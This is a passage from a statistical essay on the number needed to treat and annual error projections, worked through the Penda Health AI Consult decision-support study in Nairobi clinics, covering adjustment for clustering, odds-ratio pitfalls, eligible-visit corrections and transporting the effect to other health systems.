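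Korom and colleagues calculated the headline confidence intervals with the Katz method, a standard formula for the ratio of two rates, which ignores clustering. They also fitted regression models using generalised estimating equations, which account for similarity between visits to the same clinician. These models adjusted for the patient's age, sex and insurance, and for the clinic. Adjusting for the clinic matters because clinics in Nairobi's Thika Road corridor handled 42.8% of the visits with the tool but only 34.2% of those without it.

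The appendix gives the adjusted results as risk ratios, meaning the error rate with the tool divided by the rate without it. For diagnosis the ratio is 0.832, with an interval from 0.744 to 0.931. Subtracting each number from 1 gives a relative reduction of 16.8%, with an interval from 6.9% to 25.6%. The NNTs below apply the unadjusted and adjusted reductions to the same baselines:

| Error category | Unadjusted reduction | NNT | Adjusted reduction | NNT |
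|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11 (9 to 16) | 25.3% (9.7 to 38.2) | 14 (9 to 37) |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 28 (15 to 290) | 9.8% (−0.8 to 19.3) | 29 (NNTH 360 to ∞ to NNTB 15) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18 (12 to 42) | 16.8% (6.9 to 25.6) | 17 (11 to 42) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 14 (10 to 26) | 12.2% (5.1 to 18.8) | 14 (9 to 35) |

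The diagnosis and treatment results hold up well. The history-taking effect shrinks by about a fifth, and its interval becomes much wider. The estimate for investigations hardly changes, but its interval now includes zero, so the data behind the published NNT of 27.8 are compatible with the tool having no effect in this category. Even before adjustment, the upper end of the interval was an NNT of about 290. A second set of models, which used a different regression method and also allowed for clustering, gave similar reductions (27.8%, 9.6%, 17.3% and 12.5%).

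### Starting from an odds ratio

Many studies report an odds ratio because logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces one. The odds of an error are the share of visits with an error divided by the share without one. For treatment errors at Penda, the odds are 56.7 ÷ 43.3 = 1.31 without the tool and 49.5 ÷ 50.5 = 0.98 with it, so the odds ratio is 0.75. The risk ratio is 49.5 ÷ 56.7 = 0.87.

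A reader who mistook the 0.75 for a risk ratio would conclude that the tool removed 25% of treatment errors instead of 12.7%, and would calculate an NNT of 7 instead of 14. The correct route needs a baseline error rate, as Altman notes. The odds ratio and the baseline together give the error rate with the tool:

error rate with the tool = (odds ratio × baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline + odds ratio × baseline)

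Subtracting this from the baseline gives the absolute risk reduction, and the NNT follows as usual. Converting the two ends of the odds ratio's confidence interval in the same way gives an interval for the NNT. The size of the mistake depends on how common errors are, as these results for an odds ratio of 0.75 show:

| Baseline error rate | Correct NNT | NNT if 0.75 is misread as a risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
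| 5% | 83 | 80 |
| 35% | 16 | 11 |
| 57% | 14 | 7 |
| 90% | 34 | 4 |

In drug trials with rare outcomes, the odds ratio and risk ratio are nearly equal, so confusing them does little harm. Judged clinical errors are common enough that the same mistake can halve the NNT. The table also shows that the relative reduction for a given odds ratio depends on the baseline. An odds ratio of 0.75 corresponds to 24% fewer errors at a 5% baseline, but only 3% fewer at a 90% baseline.

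### Rounding and the choice of period

Researchers usually round an NNT up to a whole number to avoid overstating the benefit, and cautious ones round down a number needed to harm. Rounding 18.1 up to 19 is harmless in conversation, but it would lower any yearly total calculated from it by about 5%.

It is safer to keep the decimals until the end, because rounding earlier in the calculation can distort the NNT more. Rounding the error rates to 35% and 29%, for example, gives an NNT of 16.7 instead of 18.1. For inappropriate referrals, which fell from 1.6% to 0.8% of visits, the rounding of the two printed rates alone means the NNT could be anywhere between 111 and 143.

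The choice of period matters more than any of this. The NNT for treatment errors is 14 in the main period, 41 in the induction month, and about 19 when the two are combined in proportion to their visits. For investigation errors, the NNT is lower during induction (21) than in the main period (28), because the reduction was larger during induction (13.8%). The length of follow-up has a similar effect in drug trials. In one breast cancer trial that Buonaiuto and colleagues reviewed, the NNT for avoiding a recurrence or death was 36 after three years and 22 after five.

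Korom and colleagues describe the tool's effect as "significantly greater" in the main period. For treatment errors, a rough test based on the two published intervals suggests that a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if the tool worked equally well in both periods. The test ignores clustering, and accounting for it would probably raise that figure. It is plausible that the tool worked better after the induction month, but this is less certain than its benefit compared with clinicians working without it.

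### Is the reciprocal worth the trouble?

Some statisticians would drop the NNT. Hutton (2000), in *Number needed to treat*, argued that the methods proposed for its confidence intervals were wrong and that the absolute risk reduction is the better measure, for theoretical and practical reasons.

Averaging NNTs across clinics or studies gives the wrong result. Suppose a tool cuts the error rate by 10 points at one clinic and by 1 point at another with the same number of visits. The NNTs are 10 and 100, which average 55, but the average reduction is 5.5 points, which gives an NNT of about 18. Researchers who combine clinics or studies need to combine the reductions first and then take the reciprocal. Even then, the pooled NNT may not apply to any of the clinics or studies if their baseline error rates differ. Smeeth, Haines and Ebrahim (1999) call NNTs from pooled trials "usually misleading"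 in *Numbers needed to treat derived from meta-analyses*.

NNT estimates also have an unusual distribution when effects are small. *Definition, Identification, and Estimation* (2025) notes that chance can make an estimated NNT negative even when the treatment harms nobody, and that NNT estimates can cluster around two separate peaks. If the true reduction in treatment errors during the induction month was 2.4 points, about one in eight repeats of the study would have found more errors with the tool, giving a negative NNT, often in the hundreds. The other repeats would have given positive NNTs, and no estimate would have been near zero.

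Cook and Sackett argued for the NNT as a tool for doctors making decisions. A manager deciding whether to pay for software may also find "one error averted in 18 visits" easier to weigh against the cost of 18 visits than "5.5 percentage points". The evidence that the NNT is easier to understand is weak, though. According to Root and Smeeth, lay people have trouble interpreting NNTs, and studies have not shown that doctors understand them better than absolute risk reductions. *Do studies calculate the NNT appropriately?* reports an appraisal in which nearly a third of studies departed from basic recommendations for the calculation.

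Altman kept the NNT but recommended plotting it on the risk-reduction scale, where the intervals are continuous, and relabelling the axis afterwards. Most of the technical objections weaken if researchers do all the statistics in percentage points and convert to an NNT only when they present the result. This approach doesn't address the objection that many readers misunderstand what the number counts.

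### Visits helped and visits harmed

An NNT gives only the net effect. An NNT of 18 could mean that the tool helps in one visit out of 18 and makes no difference in the other 17, but it could also mean that the tool helps in more visits and does harm in others. *Personal perils* (Senn, 2018) gives an example from a trial of two drugs for ulcers of the gullet. After eight weeks, 92.1% of patients on esomeprazole had healed, compared with 87.3% on pantoprazole, which gives an NNT of 21. Perhaps 4.8% of patients would heal only on esomeprazole and nobody would heal only on pantoprazole. Or perhaps 12.7% would heal only on esomeprazole and 7.9% only on pantoprazole, in which case a doctor who could tell the patients apart could heal everyone. The trial fits both possibilities equally well because each patient took only one of the drugs.

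The same uncertainty applies to AI Consult. The tool averts a diagnostic error in a visit if there would be an error without it and there is none with it. The first condition holds in 34.5% of visits and the second in 71.0%, so the tool averts an error in at most 34.5% of visits. It averts one in at least 5.5%, which is the net reduction. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) sets out these limits for a randomised comparison, building on earlier work by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl. The share of visits in which the tool introduces an error is always 5.5 points lower than the share in which it averts one, so it lies between 0 and 29.0%.

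The number of visits per error actually averted is therefore between 3 and 18. In a comment on Senn's article, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland wrote that, in general, the NNT is only an upper limit on the number of patients treated for each one who benefits.

The share of visits in which the tool averts an error depends on why errors happen. If some patients are harder to diagnose and the tool never causes errors, the share is 5.5%. If errors were random and equally likely in every visit, the outcomes with and without the tool would be independent. The tool would then avert an error in 34.5% × 71.0% = 24.5% of visits and introduce one in 65.5% × 29.0% = 19.0%. Neither extreme is realistic, because some patients are harder to diagnose than others and the tool has probably caused some errors. The later trial's panel judged a few of its red alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

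Trial data rarely show exactly what share of patients a treatment benefits. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) applies limits of this kind to a trial of 500 stroke patients and finds that the treatment could have benefited between 15.5% and 79% of them. Narrowing such a range requires extra assumptions or another kind of data.

Scott Mueller and Pearl favour adding data on people who chose their own treatment. In their best-known example, the trial alone is compatible with the drug harming nobody, but the extra data raise the minimum share harmed to 21%. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) counters that the example gives such an exact answer only because hidden features make some patients' outcomes certain in advance.

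Greenland defended the NNT by arguing that risk ratios and risk differences can be misread in the same way. Senn agreed in principle but replied that enthusiasts for personalised medicine misuse the NNT far more often than the other measures.

Decision support has an advantage over drugs here, because researchers can compare a clinician's plans before and after the advice, as the Kano study did. Physicians can then count how many plans improved and how many got worse, instead of inferring both from a difference between two groups.

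## Multiplying the effect up to a year of visits

An NNT and a count of visits are enough to produce an annual projection:

errors averted per year = annual visits × baseline error rate × relative risk reduction = annual visits ÷ NNT

Korom and colleagues put the number of visits to Penda at 400,000 a year. At the baseline error rate of 34.5% worked out earlier, clinicians without the tool would make diagnostic errors in 138,000 of those visits. Removing 16.0% of these errors leaves about 22,100 fewer visits with one, which is the headline figure. The other published totals come from the same calculation. Korom and colleagues don't give ranges for them, so the last column applies the confidence interval for each relative reduction to the same baseline and the same 400,000 visits:

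| Error category | NNT | Published annual total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 11.3 | 35,383 | 24,400 to 45,100 |
| Investigations | 27.8 | 14,388 | 1,400 to 26,300 |
| Diagnosis | 18.1 | 22,102 | 9,500 to 33,400 |
| Treatment | 13.9 | 28,880 | 15,500 to 41,600 |

Dividing 400,000 by the printed NNT of 13.9 gives 28,777 treatment errors instead of 28,880, so the researchers evidently rounded only at the end. That is good practice, but the totals have five digits when even the first is uncertain. The paper's abstract and OpenAI's summary round the totals for diagnosis and treatment to 22,000 and 29,000, again without a range. For investigations, the analysis that allowed for clustering by clinician is compatible with anything from 27,000 fewer errors a year to 1,100 more.

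### Which visits the 400,000 includes

The multiplication works only if the visits in the annual count resemble those in which the researchers measured the effect. Penda's clinics recorded 87,931 visits in the 79 days from 30 January to 18 April 2025. That is about 1,110 a day, or 406,000 a year, so the annual count of 400,000 appears to include every visit of any kind to all 16 clinics.

The study covered far fewer. Only 52,409 of the 87,931 visits, or 59.6%, were eligible. Korom and colleagues left out the others for three reasons:

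- 29,210 visits (33.2%) were of a type that the study did not cover, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines or for laboratory tests without a consultation, routine well-baby care, a blood-pressure programme, telemedicine and dentistry.
- 3,878 visits (4.4%) took place at Penda's one clinic outside Nairobi County, and the researchers had sought approval only for Nairobi.
- In 2,434 visits (2.8%), the patient did not see a clinical officer.

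In most of the excluded visit types, clinicians don't usually write notes in the electronic record. AI Consult works from those notes, so without them it has nothing to check and a rater has nothing to score. OpenAI's summary describes the tool as running in the background of every visit, but that can be true only of visits with notes. Applying the 34.5% baseline to all 400,000 visits assumes that about a third of the people who came in to buy a medicine at the counter received a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

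If 59.6% of a year's visits are eligible, the tool can help in about 238,000 of them, and the projections fall by two fifths:

| Visits counted | Visits a year | Diagnostic errors averted | Treatment errors averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 400,000 | 22,100 | 28,900 |
| Eligible visits plus every visit to the clinic outside Nairobi (64.0%) | 256,000 | 14,100 | 18,500 |
| Eligible visits if that clinic had the same mix as the others (62.4%) | 249,000 | 13,800 | 18,000 |
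| Eligible visits only (59.6%) | 238,000 | 13,200 | 17,200 |

This correction is an inference from the paper's counts. Korom and colleagues don't report it or explain where the 400,000 comes from. That figure is unlikely to count only eligible visits, because Penda would then need about 671,000 visits a year in total, or 1,840 a day, and it recorded only 1,110 a day. OpenAI's summary gives the total as "nearly half a million", which also rules out 671,000. If the true total is close to 500,000, about 298,000 visits would be eligible and the tool would avert diagnostic errors in about 16,500 of them, still well short of 22,000.

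The clinic outside Nairobi belongs in a projection for the whole of Penda, because the researchers excluded it for administrative reasons and the tool should work as well there as anywhere else. Counting all of its visits gives the 64.0% in the table, which is an upper bound because some of its patients must also have come for over-the-counter medicines or tests.

The tool might also avert some errors in telemedicine and dental visits, since clinicians presumably take notes in them, but the study did not measure this. Each tenth of the 29,210 excluded visits in which the tool worked as well as it did in eligible visits would add about 730 averted diagnostic errors to the annual total.

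A projection based only on visits by patients who agreed to the use of their data would be too low, because the tool would check the other patients' notes too. Only 40,745 of the eligible visits met this condition, which would give about 10,200 diagnostic errors averted per year.

The later randomised trial provides a rough comparison. Research assistants screened 17,626 patients at the same clinics, including the one outside Nairobi, and Agweyu and colleagues report that 10,913 (62%) met the entry criteria. This matches the 62.4% above partly by chance. Like the 2025 study, the trial excluded planned wellness visits, but it also excluded people who did not want follow-up calls or who needed emergency care, many of whom the tool could have helped. The assistants also screened fewer than a fifth of the visits that Penda would have received over those 12 weeks, and probably saw few people who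 had come only to buy medicine.

The relative reduction and the baseline must also describe the same visits. In visits where the tool raised at least one red alert about the diagnosis, the relative reduction in diagnostic errors was 31.5%, almost twice the overall figure. Combining that number with the overall baseline and all 400,000 visits would give about 43,500 averted errors. But the 31.5% applies only to visits with such an alert, which have their own baseline and are a minority of the total.

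### Visits with an error, errors and patients

Korom and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool averts diagnostic errors "in 22,000 visits", and in their results that it leads to "22102 fewer diagnostic errors". The abstract's wording is more accurate because raters gave each visit one score for diagnosis, so a visit with two wrong diagnoses counts once. If the tool corrected one of them but the score stayed at 2, the visit would still count as an error and the projection would miss the improvement.

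The four annual totals add up to 100,753, but "100,000 errors averted" would be a misleading headline because one lapse can count as several errors. For example, a clinician who doesn't order a urine test for a feverish child may miss a urinary infection and therefore prescribe no antibiotic. Raters could mark that lapse as an error in investigations, in diagnosis and in treatment. An alert that prompts the clinician to order the test would then count as averting three errors in one visit.

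The published totals don't show how often the tool averts more than one error in the same visit. If the tool never causes errors, it averts at least one of the four kinds in between 35,383 and 100,753 visits. The lower limit applies if every other averted error occurs in a visit where the tool also averts a history-taking error, and the upper limit applies if no visit has more than one averted error. For the eligible visits alone, the limits are about 21,100 and 60,000. Narrowing the range would require counting the visits with at least one error in each group, as Abaluck and colleagues did with care plans in Kano.

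Adding up the specific failings overstates the effect even more. In their appendix, Korom and colleagues project annual totals for seven of them, including 43,247 fewer visits with no record of the relevant physical examination, 40,745 fewer with key details missing from the history, and 28,726 fewer with missing advice to the patient. The first two are each larger than the 35,383 for history-taking as a whole. This is possible because a rater could mark a failing, such as missing advice, without scoring the visit low enough to count as an error. The seven totals add up to about 172,000, but many visits are counted in several of them.

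A yearly total of averted errors can count the same patient more than once. In one case that Korom and colleagues reproduce, a child of two and a half had a blood test showing anaemia, but the clinician diagnosed only tonsillitis and added the anaemia after a red alert. If the child came back twice that year with the same untreated anaemia and the clinician overlooked it at each visit, raters could record three diagnostic errors, and a tool that caught it each time would be credited with averting three. If the first alert led to treatment that worked, the later errors would never arise, and the tool would be credited with averting one.

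Suppose the 238,000 eligible visits came from 119,000 patients who made two visits each, and errors occurred at random. The share of patients with at least one diagnostic error in the year would be 57.1% without the tool and 49.6% with it. With the tool, 13,200 fewer visits would contain an error, but about 9,000 fewer patients would have any. If the same patients had errors at both visits, because their illnesses were harder to diagnose, about 6,600 fewer patients would have any.

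Mixing the two units can distort comparisons between treatments. Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, describes two inhaled treatments for chronic lung disease that prevent flare-ups about equally well. In one analysis, 16 patients had to take the first for a year to prevent one flare-up, while in a trial of the second the number was 4. The first number is based on patients who had any flare-up. The second is probably based on every flare-up, and because a patient can have several in a year, counting them all lowers the NNT even when the drugs work equally well.

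### From seven weeks to a year

The main period of the AI Consult study lasted 49 days, about 13% of a year. Suissa warns against projecting an NNT past the end of a study, because a treatment's effect can change over time. In one of his examples, a trial of a herpes drug followed people for up to 240 days. The researchers divided the infections by the number of people in each group, got an NNT of 57, and scaled it to 38 for a full year, assuming the drug would keep working equally well. They also ignored differences in how long they followed each person. Allowing for these, Suissa puts the NNT at 45 for the 240 days.

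An NNT measured in visits avoids part of this problem because a visit has no follow-up period to extend. Projecting to a year still requires assuming that the error rate and the tool's effect in March and April hold for the remaining months. Both could change with the seasons, as the mix of illnesses does, and the effect also depends on Penda continuing the coaching that went with the alerts.

Korom and colleagues expect the effect to grow as the coaching continues, and their data on unresolved red alerts give some support for that. Among the clinicians who were best at acting on alerts, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 20% at the start of the study to zero by the end, and most other clinicians improved considerably. But the clinicians who most often left red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they may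 have been generally disengaged. Over a full year, most clinicians could therefore learn more while the rest become more fatigued, and seven weeks of data aren't enough to tell which would matter more.

### The number of events prevented in a population

Epidemiologists have a standard way to handle the gap between everyone in a population and the people a treatment can help. Heller, Gemmell and Patterson (2006), in *Helping to prioritise interventions for depression and schizophrenia*, use a measure called the number of events prevented in your population. It extends the NNT by adding how common the condition is and what share of patients will get the treatment:

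events prevented = population × prevalence × share eligible for treatment × baseline risk × relative risk reduction

Heller and his co-authors apply the calculation to a notional population of 100,000 adults. About 3,200 of them have diagnosed depression, half of whom would relapse within a year, and cognitive behaviour therapy halves that risk. The NNT is therefore 4, and dividing 3,200 by 4 gives 800 relapses that the therapy could prevent. But they estimate that 5% of these patients already receive it, set a realistic goal of 75%, and expect 58% of the additional patients to stick with it. The share who would newly receive the therapy and stick with it is (75% − 5%) × 58%, or about 41%, which reduces the estimate to 325 relapses prevented.

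Their comparison with schizophrenia shows that treatments with similar NNTs can prevent very different numbers of relapses. Early treatment of schizophrenia by specialist teams also has an NNT of about 4 for preventing a relapse. But only about 300 of the 100,000 adults have schizophrenia, so these teams would prevent 44 relapses, about a seventh as many as the therapy for depression.

Heller and colleagues also vary one input at a time, keeping the others fixed. For long-term antidepressant treatment, they estimate 227 relapses prevented, with a range of 83 to 295. The low end assumes that only 30% of patients keep taking the drugs, instead of 82%. They call such ranges 95% confidence intervals, but the ranges only span the lowest and highest results from changing one input at a time. Allowing several inputs to be wrong at once would give a wider range.

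For decision support, the formula becomes:

errors averted = all visits × share eligible × additional share covered by the tool × baseline error rate × relative risk reduction

At Penda, the share eligible is about 60%. The additional share covered depends on the comparison. Korom and colleagues compare a year in which every clinician has the tool with a year in which none do, so the share is 100% and the tool averts diagnostic errors in about 13,200 visits. During the study, clinicians who already had the tool handled 52% of the visits analysed. Extending it to their colleagues would have covered the other 48%, averting diagnostic errors in about 6,300 more visits and treatment errors in about 8,300. The larger figures are right for judging the tool's total benefit to Penda, but a manager deciding in April 2025 whether to complete the rollout would have needed the smaller ones.

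The formula for decision support has no factor for clinicians who ignore the advice. The relative reduction already reflects uptake, so multiplying by the share of advice followed would count the same loss twice. For a clinic group whose staff follow the advice less often, the formula should use a smaller relative reduction. Heller and colleagues may have counted this loss twice for the early treatment of schizophrenia. They took both the relative reduction and the 76% adherence from the same source. If that source compared everyone offered the treatment with everyone who was not, as trials usually do, the relative reduction already reflected dropouts, and the treatment would prevent 58 relapses, not 44.

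The NNT counts only the visits that the tool covers. *Calculating confidence intervals for impact numbers* treats it as equivalent to one of the impact numbers, a family of measures that Heller and colleagues proposed. Averaged over all Penda's visits, the tool averts one diagnostic error for every 30 visits, compared with one for every 18 eligible visits. Dividing the 400,000 annual visits by 30 gives the corrected number of errors averted per year.

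Once the tool is in use everywhere, nobody can observe the baseline error rate any more, and the calculation has to start from the errors that still occur. Public health researchers have the same difficulty with vaccines. *Impact of national influenza vaccination strategy in severe influenza outcomes*, a study of high-risk people in Portugal, works back from the severe cases that occurred despite vaccination:

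events averted = observed events × (effectiveness × coverage) ÷ (1 − effectiveness × coverage)

At Penda, effectiveness would be the 16% relative reduction in diagnostic errors, and coverage would be 100% of eligible visits. Clinicians with the tool would still make diagnostic errors in about 69,100 of the 238,000 eligible visits. The formula gives 69,100 × 0.16 ÷ 0.84, or about 13,200 visits, which matches the earlier projection. Taking 16% of the 69,100 gives about 11,100, which is too low because the 16% is a share of the errors clinicians would have made without the tool.

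## Carrying the result to other clinics or a whole country

The projections so far apply only to Penda, where researchers measured both the baseline error rate and the tool's effect. A projection for other clinics or a whole country requires a baseline error rate from there and an assumption about how the tool's effect changes with the baseline.

Suppose a health system has 1 million eligible visits a year and its clinicians make a diagnostic error in 10% of them. At Penda the rate was 34.5% without AI Consult and 29.0% with it. We can describe that as a relative reduction of 16%, an odds ratio of 0.78 or an absolute reduction of 5.5 percentage points. All three are correct for Penda, but they give different answers in the new system:

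- If the relative reduction stays at 16%, the error rate falls from 10% to 8.4% and the tool averts errors in 16,000 visits a year (NNT 63).
- If the odds ratio stays at 0.78, the rate falls to 7.9% and the tool averts errors in 21,000 visits (NNT 48).
- If the absolute reduction stays at 5.5 points, the rate falls to 4.5% and the tool averts errors in 55,000 visits (NNT 18).

Dividing 1 million visits by Penda's published NNT of 18 gives the estimate of 55,000 errors averted, which assumes the tool reduces the error rate by the same number of percentage points everywhere. That is hard to believe here, because the tool would have to remove 55% of diagnostic errors in a system where only 10% of visits have one, when it removed 16% at Penda. At any baseline below 5.5%, the projected error rate would be negative.

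A fourth option is to count the visits without an error. Their share rose from 65.5% to 71.0% at Penda, a relative increase of 8.4%. If that increase stays constant, the new system goes from 90% to 97.6% and the tool averts errors in 76,000 visits. The order of the four answers reverses when errors are more common than at Penda:

| What stays constant | Errors averted per million visits, 10% baseline | 34.5% baseline (Penda) | 60% baseline |
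|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction in errors | 16,000 | 55,000 | 96,000 |
| Odds ratio | 21,000 | 55,000 | 62,000 |
| Absolute reduction | 55,000 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Relative increase in error-free visits | 76,000 | 55,000 | 34,000 |

For other Kenyan clinics, a baseline error rate above Penda's is probably more realistic than 10%. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's earlier rule-based software, along with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines for some common conditions from the national level of 40% to over 90% within a year. This suggests that clinicians elsewhere start with a higher error rate, although guideline adherence is not the same as the error rate that the physician panel measured.

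### Which measure travels best

Most of the evidence comes from pooled trials of medical treatments. *Can we individualize the ‘number needed to treat’?* took 55 pooled analyses from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical trials, and compared each trial with the combined result of the others. Under the best-performing methods, a trial's odds ratio or risk ratio agreed with that of the other trials at least 82% of the time, even when baseline risks differed substantially. Absolute risk reductions agreed only 54% to 65% of the time. "Agreed" means that the difference was not statistically significant. Small trials can pass this test easily, but the same trials were tested on every measure.

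In a sample of 551 systematic reviews, *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002) also found that absolute reductions were the least consistent measure. Risk ratios and odds ratios were equally consistent on average. In a further 114 analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad event had the largest absolute benefit in the trials with the highest baseline. That fits a constant relative reduction and is evidence against the bottom row of the table above.

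In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) used a much larger set of 64,929 Cochrane analyses to compare I², the share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. I² was higher for the absolute reduction than for the ratios in about 40% of the analyses and lower in 10% to 15%. They call this supporting evidence rather than proof, partly because I² is unreliable when an analysis contains few trials.

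Cochrane's handbook and GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, both tell clinicians to combine a patient's own baseline risk with the relative risk, as Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps*. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) applies this method to a lung-screening trial. The six-year risk was 6.8% in the trial's control group but 15.0% in a US survey population. With the risk ratio held at 0.92, the absolute reduction grows from 0.53 to 1.23 percentage points and the NNT falls from 189 to 81. The interval around the 1.23-point reduction runs from 0.04 to 2.41 points, so the NNT could be anywhere from 41 to 2,500.

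The dispute is over whether to use the risk ratio or the odds ratio. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want researchers to abandon the risk ratio and calculate every NNT from the odds ratio. They argue mainly that a risk ratio cannot stay constant at every baseline risk. A treatment that doubles a 30% risk cannot double a 60% risk, so risk ratios move towards 1 as the event becomes more common. They report this pattern in 140,620 trials from Cochrane reviews.

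Xiao, Chen and colleagues replied in *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?* that odds ratios also change with the baseline risk, and tend to fall as it rises. Chance could explain some of that, because a control group that happens to have many events will have both a high apparent baseline and a low odds ratio. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) examined 20,198 analyses in a second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, and called the case for the odds ratio circular. Doi and colleagues' derivation holds the odds ratio fixed and shows that the risk ratio must then vary, but holding the risk ratio fixed makes the odds ratio vary instead. For example, a constant 16% relative reduction means an odds ratio of 0.83 at a 10% baseline and 0.68 at 60%.

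Applying the same relative effect to a higher baseline can give an impossible rate above 100%, but this is a problem mainly for treatments that raise a risk. A tool that removes 16% of errors gives an error rate between 0% and 100% at any baseline.

In the 10% system, switching between the two ratios changes the projection from 16,000 to 21,000. The confidence interval for Penda's relative reduction (6.9% to 24.2%) gives a wider range, from 6,900 to 24,200, so at a low baseline the choice of ratio matters less than the size of the original sample. The baseline can matter more than either. In an example from Doi and colleagues, a cancer treatment has an NNT of 58 by the odds ratio and 80 by the risk ratio at a stated baseline mortality of 10%, but those numbers are right for a baseline of 5%. At 10%, they would be 30 and 40.

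### When the tool causes errors too

The case for a constant relative reduction also depends on how a treatment works. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) borrows the example of a Russian roulette trial. The game kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived the trial. As deaths from other causes become more common, the absolute effect shrinks, but the survival rate among players stays at five sixths of the rate among non-players.

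A decision support tool can avert an error only in a visit that would otherwise have had one. If it catches the same share of errors everywhere and never causes any, it reduces errors by the same percentage in every clinic. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) also concludes that the relative reduction is constant for treatments that reduce a risk, under certain assumptions about what determines whether a treatment has an effect.

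AI Consult probably does cause some errors, and then the calculation needs two terms:

net reduction = baseline × share of errors averted − (1 − baseline) × share of error-free visits in which the tool causes an error

Penda's net reduction of 5.5 points fits many combinations of the two shares, and they lead to very different results in the system with a 10% baseline:

| Share of errors averted | Share of error-free visits given an error | Net result per million visits at a 10% baseline |
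|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0% | 16,000 fewer errors |
| 20% | 2.1% | about 800 fewer errors |
| 25% | 4.8% | 18,000 more errors |

Where errors are rare, the tool can prevent few of them but could still lead clinicians to change many correct decisions. The same tool could therefore help at Penda but have no effect, or cause harm, in a system with better clinicians. Assuming the same relative reduction at a low baseline error rate is cautious only if the tool rarely misleads clinicians, although it is often presented as the cautious choice.

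A rough estimate suggests that the 4.8% scenario is too pessimistic. The panel in the 2026 trial judged 4.2% of red alerts somewhat or plainly unsafe or inappropriate. If a little under half of visits get a red alert, as at the start of the 2025 study, about 2% of visits get a bad one, and clinicians do not follow all of those. However, yellow alerts and distraction could add errors that the panel did not look for.

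### Matching the baseline to the effect

A 10% baseline may also reflect a different way of counting errors. Penda's 34.5% comes from a panel that scored notes on its own scale, and a health ministry that counts only serious misdiagnoses will report a lower number for the same care. Applying the 16% reduction to that lower number assumes that the tool removes serious errors at the same rate as other errors. Penda's results give little support for this, since the relative reduction was 51% for inappropriate referrals and about 3% for wrong doses.

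Rater mistakes cause a similar problem even when the definitions match. The raters in the earlier example had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If a tool truly removes a quarter of errors everywhere, these raters would report a relative reduction of 14% where the true baseline is 40%. Where it is 10%, they would report a fall from 26% to 24.5%, a relative reduction of 6%, because most of what they flag is false alarms. The tool's relative effect would look much weaker at the second place, although it is the same at both.

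Case mix also affects the projection. As an invented example, suppose clinicians make diagnostic errors in 20% of simple visits and 60% of complicated ones, and the tool prevents 10% of the errors in simple visits and 20% in complicated ones. A clinic group where 36% of visits are complicated has a baseline error rate of 34.4% and a relative reduction of 16%, similar to Penda's. In a system where only 10% are complicated, the baseline is 24% and the relative reduction is 12.5%, so the tool averts errors in 30,000 of every million visits. Applying Penda's overall relative reduction to that baseline would give 39,000.

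When health economists apply international trials to a single country, Jansen, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, recommend predicting outcomes for each kind of patient and then averaging them using that country's mix of patients. In their view, the choice of effect measure only determines how much of the difference between populations goes into the baseline and how much into the effect. The baseline and the effect need to be compatible with each other and describe the target population.

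Carrying AI Consult's result to other clinics would require knowing the tool's effect in each kind of visit, but Korom and colleagues mostly report it for all visits together. They found no obvious trend in the effect by case severity, which is mildly reassuring, though with about 3,150 rated visits in the main period, only a large trend would show up.

### Installing the tool without the campaign

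The 16% relative reduction in diagnostic errors also depends on the campaign Penda ran to get clinicians to use the tool. In the induction month, before the campaign, the reduction was 6.4%, with an interval from −5.6% to 17.1%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% that month, compared with 12.7% in the main period. At a 10% baseline error rate, a ministry that installs the software and expects the induction figure would project 6,400 diagnostic errors averted per million visits, instead of 16,000.

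The campaign took a lot of work. Penda's leaders could see the notes, alerts and final decisions for more than 8,000 model responses a day. Peer champions coached their colleagues every week, and many clinicians were surprised by how they ranked against others. Penda also recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Penda could do this as a company that employs its clinicians and can draw on all their records, but a ministry overseeing thousands of separate clinics may lack both the data and the coaches.

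The induction month is an imperfect test of the tool without coaching, because at first the software was slow, clinicians could not reliably see red alerts, and engineers were still rewriting the model's instructions. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% afterwards. Part of the later improvement must therefore come from repairs, which a new site would also benefit from, although connecting the tool to a different record system could bring new faults. The effect without coaching may lie between the induction and main-period figures.

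Coaching also had no visible benefit for investigations, where the tool's effect was larger in the induction month than afterwards. The quality of the alerts may explain this. Treatment errors occurred in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended green. For investigations, the figures were 29% and 31%, so there was little reason to expect that acting on more red alerts would reduce errors.

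Clinicians had to ask for advice in Penda's earlier version. Penda's quality team audited 100 visits, gave 85 of the responses one of the top two scores out of five, and judged none unsafe. But clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice when they did. If a tool's effect were the same in every visit, 60% use would cut a 16% reduction to 9.6%. The loss would be smaller if clinicians opened the tool mainly for difficult patients, and larger if they skipped it when they were confident but wrong.

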